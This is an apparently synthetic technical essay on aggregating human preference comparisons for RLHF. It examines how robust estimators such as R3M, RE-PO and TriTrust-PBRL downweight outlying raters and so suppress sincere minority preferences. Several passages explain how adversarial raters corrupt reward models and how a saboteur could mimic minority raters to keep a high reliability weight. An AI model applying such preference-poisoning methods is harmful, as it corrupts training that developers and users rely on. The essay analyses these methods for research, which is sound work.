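# Removing outlying raters versus keeping minority preferences in human feedback

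## Raters, comparisons and what counts as an outlier

Developers train AI chat systems partly on people's judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the system learns from many such comparisons. Raters often disagree. Some are tired or careless, some click at random to collect their pay, and a few may want to damage the system. Statistical methods can detect such raters by their pattern of disagreement and reduce their influence. But other raters disagree because they sincerely want different answers than most people do, and their pattern can look much the same.

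In crowdsourcing, firms pay many strangers online to do small tasks, and researchers in this field have mostly treated disagreement among raters as a defect in the data. But much of that disagreement is information to researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that reflect or serve people with differing values.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Comparisons are useful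 because many people who could not write the ideal reply to a delicate question can still say which of two replies they prefer.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. In practice, the developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the whole model on the comparisons, so that it can also score answers no rater has read. A newer variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same formula but fits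 the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

The final stage of training can exaggerate small differences. In the mathematical ideal that Liu and colleagues set out, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer the first 80% of the time, the score gap is 1.39. With τ = 1, the trained model also gives the first answer 80% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it gives the second answer about once in a million times. A preference expressed in one of every five choices then almost disappears from the model's answers, even though no raters were removed.

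The formula gives each answer one score, the same for every rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, so it treats any difference between them as chance. Under this assumption, an outlying comparison is one to which the fitted scores give a low probability, and an outlying rater is someone who makes many such comparisons, whether or not they are careless or dishonest.

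### An example population

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 80 form a majority and 20 a minority. On 70% of the answer pairs, the shared pairs, everyone prefers the same answer. On the other 30%, the contested pairs, the minority prefers the opposite answer from the majority. Each rater picks their preferred answer with probability 0.8 on every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 between the two answers, with the sign reversed for the minority on contested pairs.

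The 20 are therefore just as careful as the 80 and agree with them about most things. Real populations have more than two groups, and some people are more confident than others, but the simple version is enough to calculate with.

Contested pairs need not be obviously political or moral. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater who prefers the 1963 answer may understand the question and be sincere.

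### Robust estimators, trimming and downweighting

A robust estimator stays accurate when a limited share of the data is corrupt. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the smallest fraction of outliers that can ruin the estimate. For example, the numbers 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 have a mean of 5.2 and a median of 5. If someone changes the last 6 to 600, the mean jumps to 124 and the median stays at 5. A single bad value can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays reliable until half the data are bad. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that no estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half. Beyond that point the bad values outnumber the good ones, and no one can tell from the numbers alone which group is which.

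A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so no rater can enter an extreme value such as 600. Reversed choices can still put the answers in the wrong order. If 80 of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B and a saboteur reverses 31 of those 80 choices, B wins by 51 to 49.

Trimming means removing the raters or comparisons that fit the model badly. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who inspects the data and changes up to a share ε of it in any way. Its method fits the scores to the share 1 − ε of the data that fits best. With 1,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, the algorithm drops the 100 that the current scores make least probable, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

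The user has to choose ε in advance. *The Trimmed Mean in Non-parametric Regression Function Estimation* (2019) proves that the trimmed mean, a simpler estimator, can withstand a share of corruption equal to the share of data it trims. Trimming too little lets an attacker distort the estimate, while trimming too much removes honest data. Even if all raters share the same preferences and pick the better answer with probability 0.8, one comparison in five goes the wrong way by chance, and those comparisons fit the model worst.

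Mandal and colleagues attribute bad preference data to people who manipulate it and to "inherent human subjectivity", so their category of corruption includes both sabotage and unusual tastes. This simplification is reasonable for proving theorems about worst cases, but it describes the 20 raters above poorly.

Downweighting keeps suspect raters or comparisons but gives them less influence. For example, four comparisons from a rater with a quarter of the usual weight affect the scores as much as one comparison from a fully trusted rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability weight for each rater and uses it to scale how strongly that rater's comparisons affect the model.

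Some methods go further and count a suspect comparison backwards. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives answer A a 0.9 chance of being better, but the rater chose B. With w = 1, the rater's choice has a probability of 0.1, and the comparison pushes the model strongly toward B. With w = ½, the probability is 0.5 and the comparison has no effect on the model. With w = 0, the method treats the rater's choice as the opposite of the truth, so the probability is 0.9 and the comparison supports A. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at 1.

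Luo and colleagues openly state that their method depends on most comparisons being reliable. Reversing every choice and replacing every weight w with 1 − w would give exactly as good a fit. The algorithm reaches the solution that treats the raters as reliable because it starts from an ordinary fit to all the data, which leans towards the larger group where raters conflict.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a single number, β, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. It ranges from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for someone who answers at random, to −1 for an adversary who reverses every preference. Measured against the majority's scores, a minority rater in the example has β = 1 on shared pairs and β = −1 on contested ones, so no single value describes that person. Some newer models let reliability vary with the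 type of question, which would help here, but it would still be wrong to call the rater "unreliable".

### Four kinds of rater

A noisy rater tries to do the task but makes many random errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes among the causes. Another cause is having no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and their answers on several issues were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

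A spammer clicks at random or by a fixed habit, such as always choosing the answer on the left. An adversarial rater reads the answers and reports false preferences to change the result. A rater with a sincere minority preference reads the answers carefully and reports honestly.

All four can look like outliers. The table shows how often each would pick the answer the majority prefers. The noisy rater's error rate was chosen to make the comparison clear, and the adversary reverses the choices a majority rater would make.

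| Rater | Shared pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Minority rater | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Noisy rater | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Spammer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adversarial rater | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who looks only at overall agreement can't tell the minority rater from the noisy one. On contested pairs alone, the minority rater has the same agreement rate as the adversary. Together, the two middle columns distinguish all five rows, but the developer can compute them only after identifying the contested pairs, and an adversary could reverse only some of its choices.

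The type of question can help show whether an outlying answer is an error or a sincere minority view. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. When raters count how often a name occurs in a document, a different count is an error. When they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their disagreement is informative. Kraus and Kroll warn that errors and lapses also occur in subjective tasks, so an odd answer on a contested subject isn't necessarily sincere. High agreement doesn't prove quality either. They describe researchers who drilled raters to judge television violence consistently, which resulted in *America's Funniest Home Videos* being placed in the same category as a crime series.

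Other developers look for contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out annotation errors, which are logical inconsistencies, and keeps annotation disagreements. The distinction is sensible, but the paper describes the disagreements worth keeping as variation in which "the core preference relationship remains intact". On a plain reading, that includes raters who differ over how much better an answer is, but it does not obviously include the minority on a contested pair, who prefer the other answer.

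### Two claims in the word "legitimate"

Defenders of minority raters often call the raters' disagreement legitimate, which implies both that the preference is sincere and that it ought to count. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on sincerity, arguing that there is no point in debating how to combine preferences before checking that the recorded choices are preferences at all. Developers can collect data to help with this check by repeating or rewording the question for the same person and seeing whether the answer changes.

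The second claim is about whether a preference should count. If a rater steadily prefers answers that mock a religious group, repeated questions may establish beyond doubt that the preference is real, but they will not settle whether an AI system should give it any weight. A view about care for the dying, meanwhile, may deserve a hearing even if the rater who chose it was guessing. Evidence has some bearing on whether a preference should count, for instance when it shows that an answer would lead to injury. But how much injury should disqualify a preference is a moral and political judgment, and people disagree about whose dissent ought to count.

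### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

The drawbacks of dropping minority preferences depend on what the system is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, such a model would present both. Someone has to decide which answers fall within the window, and deciding badly produces false balance.

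A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that the user specifies, so a minority user could ask for the minority's answer and get it. The developer must decide which viewpoints to allow, and broad labels can lead to stereotypes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that if a model changes its answer when someone names a group, that doesn't show that the new answer represents the group.

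A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In the example, the minority's answer should appear 20% of the time on contested pairs if the target is what the 100 raters prefer, but 32% of the time if the target is what they click, because the majority's slips add to the minority's choices. Sorensen and colleagues note two further difficulties: harmful opinions can be common, and a general-purpose system has no obvious target population.

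An ordinary reward model serves none of the three directly, because it ranks answers on one scale. Chua and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the losing answer was bad or that it was merely less popular. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each question. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A system that keeps a single winner would discard all but one of these answers.

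That number is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of questions. The study still establishes that people often find more than one answer acceptable. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for the further claim that the discarded answers reflect coherent local or cultural viewpoints.

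Removing outlying raters is risky because, once the 20 are gone, the only votes left for their answers on contested pairs are the majority's mistakes. No one could work out from those what the 20 wanted. Keeping everyone is also risky, because careless and hostile choices then affect the scores too. Shejole and colleagues found that the rankings from a plain Bradley–Terry fit got substantially worse as they added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters.

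## How robust estimators treat raters who disagree with the majority

A developer who keeps every rater still has to combine their comparisons, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does this by pooling them. On a contested pair in the example, the 100 raters together choose the majority's answer in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The fitted score gap is ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, compared with 1.39 for the majority alone. Including the 20 minority raters cuts the gap almost in half, to a value that matches neither group's preferences.

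### What ordinary pooling computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when comparisons depend on something the reward model never receives as input, such as who the rater is, the ordinary fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its probability of winning a comparison, averaged over all the answers it could face.

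With only two answers, this is majority rule, but with three, the highest score can go to an answer that most raters rank below another. Suppose 55 raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 45 rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. On average, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%, so B gets the highest score. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner because it beats every other answer head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such a winner among the known defects of Borda-like training.

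It looks less like a defect from the minority's side. B is the first choice of the 45 and the second choice of the 55. It wins when everyone is counted, but A would win if a filter removed the 45 as outliers.

Under the same arithmetic, raters can gain by lying about their preferences. If the 55 pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive whenever a developer pools their comparisons in the ordinary way.

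Pooling also ignores how much an answer matters to people. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20 students each gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 120 points, but answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it receives. But they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

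The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value for each answer. A real reward model is a neural network that must generalise from a limited and uneven set of pairs, so it will only approximately match the Borda count. The theorem still provides a baseline for ordinary pooling, which gives every comparison equal weight. Robust estimators change those weights.

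### R3M caps the pull of a misfitting comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed R3M, which adds an adjustable outlier term δ to every comparison. Let g be the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The model becomes

P(recorded choice) = σ(g + δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

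A large δ can explain away a choice that the scores make improbable. To stop the fit from explaining everything away, R3M charges a penalty of λ per unit of δ. It looks for the scores and outlier terms that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

−ln σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|.

For a single comparison, raising δ lowers the first part at the rate 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model currently gives the recorded choice, and raises the penalty at the rate λ. So δ stays at zero as long as 1 − P is below λ. If 1 − P is larger, δ grows until the two rates are equal, at P = 1 − λ.

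The rate 1 − P is also how strongly the comparison pulls the scores toward the chosen answer, so R3M limits that pull to λ. A choice with a probability of 0.1 pulls with strength 0.9 in the ordinary fit, but with strength 0.5 when λ = 0.5. Choices that fit the scores well are unaffected.

On the contested pair, 68 of every 100 comparisons pull toward the majority's answer and 32 pull the other way. Let p be the fitted probability of the majority's answer. The ordinary fit balances these pulls at 68(1 − p) = 32p, which gives p = 0.68. With λ = 0.5, each of the 32 opposing comparisons pulls with a strength of only 0.5, so the balance is 68(1 − p) = 16, which gives p = 0.76 and a score gap of 1.18. With λ = 0.3, the balance is 68(1 − p) = 9.6, which gives p = 0.86 and a gap of 1.81, wider than the 1.39 that the majority raters would have produced alone.

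Some of this widening occurs because R3M also limits the influence of accidental rating errors. This increases the gap on pairs where all raters share a preference from 1.39 to 1.95 with λ = 0.5 and to 2.51 with λ = 0.3. A developer could offset a proportional increase in all the gaps by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model. But the gap on contested pairs grows faster, from 54% of the shared gap in the ordinary fit to 61% with λ = 0.5 and 72% with λ = 0.3. The fitted scores therefore distinguish less between pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs on which a fifth of the raters disagree with the rest.

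R3M can't separate the minority's choices from the majority's mistakes because it has no information about who made each comparison. Of the 32 choices against the majority's answer, 16 come from minority raters reporting what they want and 16 from majority raters making mistakes. R3M applies the same cap to all 32. Bukharin and colleagues list "personal bias" among the reasons raters give incorrect answers, so their idea of corruption, like that of Mandal and colleagues, probably includes sincere minority preferences.

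The size of the effect depends on λ, which the developer has to tune. For a summarisation task, Bukharin and colleagues tried 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. In the example, a λ of 0.65 would raise the contested gap only slightly, from the ordinary 0.75 to 0.82. The two higher values wouldn't change it, because the opposing comparisons pull with a strength of only 0.68 to begin with. In the robot tasks, the best settings ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. R3M would therefore have little effect on this minority at the settings used for text, but a large effect at the lower settings from the robot experiments.

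### What the R3M results show

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated walking robots. They generated the comparisons by computer from a known reward, then corrupted them by making close calls more random, giving too much weight to the most recent behaviour, or reversing the clearest comparisons. R3M beat the ordinary fit in 26 of 27 settings, although results varied a lot between runs. For a four-legged robot with moderately random choices, R3M raised performance from 67% to 85% of what training on the true reward achieved.

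The experiments with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, used real human comparisons. An automatic judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, the judge preferred the DPO model's replies 59.9% of the time and those of DPO with R3M 64.1% of the time. On summarisation, the rates were 57.7% and 62.1%, and a simpler method that dropped badly fitting pairs and retrained did about as well, at 62.6%. Each test used 800 prompts, which gives each rate a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not large.

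R3M assigned positive outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues read this as evidence of noisy preferences, and they found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the flagged choices than with the rest. That supports the idea that many flagged choices are errors, but Claude 3 would also disagree with sincere minority choices if its preferences resemble the majority's. The robot experiments can't show whether R3M flags errors or minority preferences either, because every departure from the known reward was an error by construction.

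R3M also comes with a theorem. It bounds the error in the scores by a constant times

4s/n + C|S||A|/n,

where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number that are corrupted, |S| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and possible answers, and C is another constant. The second part shrinks as data accumulate. The first part shrinks only if corrupted comparisons grow more slowly than the whole sample, for instance if a tenfold larger dataset contains only three times as many of them. A few isolated accidents might meet that condition. A minority doesn't, because recruiting more raters from the same population recruits more of the minority too. In the example, minority raters judging contested pairs supply 20% × 30% = 6% of all comparisons. That is 60 in the first thousand and 60,000 in the first million, and the first part of the bound never falls.

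The theorem's guarantee also does not cover R3M as used in the experiments. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in a formula that divides the fit by n as well, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the notation above. No comparison can pull with a strength above 1, so at that setting every outlier term is zero and the estimator is a Bradley–Terry fit with bounded scores. The experiments used smaller penalties.

Trimming is harsher than R3M on the comparisons it selects. The method of Mandal and colleagues drops them, so they have no pull, while R3M leaves each one a pull of λ. If trimming removed half of the 32 opposing choices on the contested pair, the gap would rise to ln(68/16) = 1.45. If it removed all of them, nothing in the data would limit the gap.

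### Reliability weights from Dawid–Skene to RE-PO

When the data record who made each comparison, a developer can judge raters instead of single choices. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating observers' error rates without an answer key in 1979. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts with a provisional error rate for each rater and uses these rates to estimate how probable each possible answer is for every item. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate how often each rater was right, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Many later tools, including MACE and CrowdTruth, also infer a rater's quality from the other raters' answers, and developers use them for ordinary labelling tasks.

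If a rater is right with probability η, their vote shifts the log-odds of an answer by ln(η/(1 − η)), which is the vote's weight. If the majority's answers serve as the truth, majority raters count as right 80% of the time, and each of their votes has a weight of 1.39. Minority raters count as right on 62% of all pairs, so each of their votes has a weight of 0.49, and it takes almost three of them to offset one majority vote.

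The minority raters keep that low weight on the shared pairs, where they are exactly as accurate as everyone else. When one majority rater and two minority raters judge a shared pair and only the majority rater chooses wrongly, weights that match their real accuracy on such pairs give the right answer a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights, the sum is 0.49 + 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.41, and the probability drops to 40%, so the method favors the wrong answer, which harms the majority as well as the minority.

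Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues introduced in 2013, brought this approach to comparisons. For a pair with score gap d, rater k prefers the first answer with probability

η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d).

Here η_k is the probability that rater k reports the preference without reversing it. The factor σ(d) already accounts for ordinary mistakes, so a majority rater in the example has η = 1. If the scores match the majority's, the minority raters get η = 0.70, because 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.62. The model therefore treats their different preferences on 30% of pairs as a 30% chance of misreporting on any pair.

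Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted the idea to language models. Their method, first posted under the name RPO, computes a confidence w for each comparison. If the current model gives the recorded choice a probability of P, then

w = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η)).

The rater's new reliability η is the average of w over all their comparisons. The language model then trains on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. The net pull toward the recorded choice is w − P, where P is the probability the model gives that choice. If P is 0.2, the pull in ordinary training is 0.8. With a rater reliability of 0.9, w is 0.69 and the pull falls to 0.49. With a reliability of 0.74, it falls to 0.22. If the reliability is below 0.5, the pull is negative, and training moves the model away from the recorded choice.

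An early lean toward one side can grow because the scores determine the reliabilities, which then determine the next scores. The table applies the Crowd-BT formula to the example, alternating between fitting the scores and fitting the minority's reliability. The majority's reliability stays at 1 to keep the calculation simple. The first row is the ordinary pooled fit.

| Round | Minority raters' reliability | Score gap on contested pairs |
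|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Limit | 0.74 | 1.15 |

The first fit leans toward the majority's answer because 80 people outvote 20. The 20 look somewhat unreliable against the resulting scores, so the next fit gives them less influence and leans further toward the majority, which makes them look even less reliable. This happens without any new evidence. In this case their influence stays well above zero because they agree with the majority on 70% of pairs. They would lose more influence if more pairs were contested.

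Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They assume that a single set of true preferences exists, which the minority disputes. They also acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong choices. They start from instruction-tuned models, which give reasonable first guesses about spelling or arithmetic. On a contested pair, however, the starting model's initial probabilities partly determine which raters appear reliable.

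### What the RE-PO results show

RE-PO's gains on standard tests are fairly consistent. Cao and colleagues combined it with four training methods and two language models, then measured how often the trained models beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test. After a correction for answer length, RE-PO beat the plain method in all eight cases. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came with DPO on Mistral 7B. Label smoothing, a much simpler remedy that treats every recorded choice as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight cases. RE-PO's performance also depended on the initial reliability value, with 0.9 giving the 35.5% and 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 giving about 31%.

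The data behind those eight results didn't identify raters, so the method estimated one reliability for everybody and could not have penalised a minority as a group. MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons with 227 identified raters, is a better test. On it, RE-PO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. RE-PO estimated high reliability for most raters and low reliability for a noticeable number of others. The higher win rates suggest that giving the low-reliability raters less influence improved the answers by the judge's standards. A single win rate can't show whether those raters were careless or had different tastes, because it would look much the same in both cases.

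Cao and colleagues also tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's choices as the truth and adding known amounts of random error to copies of the data. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the real ones, which is good evidence that the method can measure random error. The experiment did not include raters who consistently differ on one kind of question.

Random error also makes it hard to tell how much bad data there is to remove. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of comparisons in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent". In the example, 23.6% of comparisons go against the majority's answer even though every rater is honest and equally careful.

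*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* criticises standard methods for training on heavily disputed pairs as if the raters were unanimous. Its method scales each update by how far the reliable raters agree. On contested pairs, this should keep the model closer to where it started than full updates toward the majority's answer would. How much a rater's disagreement counts still depends partly on a reliability weight.

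### TriTrust-PBRL and reversed votes

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that removing a hostile rater wastes information. A rater who always reports the opposite of the truth is as informative as one who always reports the truth, if the developer knows to reverse the hostile rater's answers. The paper's method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each rater a signed trust value α and models the chance that the rater prefers the first answer as σ(αd). This value plays the same role as β in the model of Shejole and colleagues, and a negative α reverses the rater's choices.

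The method estimates each rater's trust by gradient descent, which adjusts each number in small steps to improve the fit. A rater's trust rises when their choices agree with the current scores more than α predicts, and falls when they agree less. Each choice counts in proportion to the score gap on that pair, so a disagreement lowers trust more when the gap is larger.

The formula has the same kind of ambiguity as the weights of Luo and colleagues. It depends only on the product of α and d, which stays the same if both change sign. A gap of 1.39 with trust 1 and a gap of −1.39 with trust −1 both predict that the rater picks the first answer 80% of the time. Rewards R and trust values α therefore fit a whole dataset exactly as well as −R and −α, which reverse the ranking of the answers and treat honest raters as liars. A system trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what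 the developer wanted. More comparisons can't resolve the ambiguity, because both solutions predict them equally well.

Hosseini and colleagues start all scores at zero and give all raters equal trust, so the first update is close to a plain vote count. The larger group of raters sets the direction of the scores, and the trust values then adjust to that direction. This works when reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, which the team calls the reliable-majority condition.

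In their simulations, the method's success depended sharply on whether reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversaries. With ten raters in every possible mixture of types, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and performed near chance when the two groups were equal in size. Raters who answered at random made little difference. When the scores started from large random values instead, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary.

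In simulated robot tasks, reversing the adversary's preferences helped. With one adversary among four raters, a robot arm trained with TriTrust swept an object into a target in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the same training system with equal weights for all raters, stayed near zero, and the best competing method succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. A known adversary was also more useful than a rater who guessed. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters and three random ones, replacing one random rater with an adversary raised the score from 263 to 533.

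All these raters were computer programs, and the adversaries opposed the true reward on every kind of comparison. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a rater that behaved like an adversary a quarter or half of the time and like a reliable rater otherwise. Its estimated trust settled near zero or slightly above, so the method discounted its answers without reversing them. Minority raters are similar because they also oppose the scores only part of the time, though they do so on particular pairs rather than at random.

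If the majority's trust value is set to 1, the best-fitting value for the 20 minority raters in the example is about 0.39. TriTrust uses trust twice when it updates the scores, once inside the formula and once as an extra weight, so the influence of a choice shrinks with the square of trust. A minority rater therefore has about 15% of a majority rater's influence for the same misfit, on both shared and contested pairs. The score gap on contested pairs is 1.29, close to what the majority alone would have produced.

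The next table gives the settled gaps for each estimator. The last column shows how often a model trained with τ = 1 would give the minority's answer on a contested pair, if the original model gave both answers equally often.

| Estimator | Gap on shared pairs | Gap on contested pairs | Minority's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, all raters | 1.39 | 0.75 | 32% |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 24% |
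| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 2.51 | 1.81 | 14% |
| Reliability weights (Crowd-BT formula) | 1.46 | 1.15 | 24% |
| TriTrust-PBRL | 1.43 | 1.29 | 22% |
| Ordinary fit, majority raters only | 1.39 | 1.39 | 20% |

The 20 raters keep a positive trust value only because they agree with the majority on most pairs. If a share c of all pairs is contested, they pick the majority's answer on a share 0.8 − 0.6c of the total. When c exceeds 0.5, this share falls below one half and their best-fitting trust value becomes negative. Early in training, while the score gaps on contested pairs are still small, the threshold for c is nearer 0.65, but it falls to 0.5 as the scores approach the majority's.

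With 70% of pairs contested, the trust value would be −0.39. TriTrust would then count a minority rater's vote for an answer as a vote against it, even on the 30% of pairs where the minority and the majority want the same thing. It would treat minority raters as partial adversaries, although they are as honest and careful as before. In some cases, no analysis of the comparisons could distinguish such raters from partial adversaries. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

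The share of contested pairs also depends on which questions the developer asks. Two groups that agree about most things could disagree on well over half the pairs in a dataset about abortion, religion and immigration. An estimator could reverse the votes of the same 20 people in that dataset and treat them as fairly trustworthy in one about cooking and spreadsheets.

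## When sincere dissent and sabotage produce the same data

A method with signed trust values, such as TriTrust-PBRL, can reverse a liar's votes, but comparisons alone can't show who is lying. A sincere rater with unusual preferences and a saboteur with ordinary ones can produce the same data, however many comparisons they make.

### Opposite motives, identical choices

Suppose the majority gives each answer a score s, and let d = s(A) − s(B). A sincere rater with the opposite preferences has the scores −s, so the gap between A and B is −d for this person. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

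P(sincere rater chooses A) = σ(−d).

A saboteur shares the majority's scores but always reports the answer they like less. They privately prefer A with probability σ(d), and they report A only when they privately prefer B, so

P(saboteur reports A) = 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d).

With a gap of 1.39, both raters choose A 20% of the time. Their probabilities match on every pair, so if each choice is independent of the others, both are equally likely to produce any given record of choices. Suppose a developer initially believes that 20 raters in 100 hold the minority preference and one more is imitating them. The odds that a given dissenter is sincere start at 20 to 1 and do not change, even after a million comparisons.

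The argument doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. If someone who would choose A with probability p reverses their choices, they choose A with probability 1 − p, and another person could sincerely choose A with that probability. The argument also applies to the 20 minority raters in the example, who disagree with the majority on only 30% of pairs. A saboteur could imitate them by answering honestly where the two groups agree and reversing their choices only where the groups disagree. The honest answers would also help the saboteur by keeping their reliability weight up.

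Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who wants a thing and pursues it acts like someone who wants the opposite and always works against their own wishes. A third person, such as a spammer, might behave the same way out of fixed habit, regardless of what they want.

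Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so further observation can't help. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the reversed explanation takes only slightly more code than the original. This part of the argument is less formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that don't come from observation. One such assumption is that most raters report what they prefer, which is reasonable for a pool of paid raters but doesn't identify the exceptions.

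### One comparison per rater

With only one comparison from each rater, a developer can't tell that the minority exists. On a contested pair in the example, 68% of comparisons favour the majority's answer. A hundred identical raters who each choose that answer with probability 0.68 would produce the same data. The minority is also undetectable if raters make many comparisons but the dataset doesn't record who made which.

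A partial exception arises when raters compare three or more answers to the same question. Suppose the majority ranks A above B and B above C, with a score gap of 1.39 at each step, and the minority has the reverse ranking. Across all raters, A beats B in 68% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. If all raters shared one set of scores, A would then beat C in 82% of comparisons, but in this mixed population the figure is only 76%. A developer who noticed the shortfall might suspect hidden groups, but the shortfall could equally mean that the raters are all alike and the Bradley–Terry formula describes them badly.

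### What repeated comparisons reveal

When the same raters judge many of the same pairs, a developer can measure how often any two of them agree. If two raters choose the majority's answer with probabilities p and q, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

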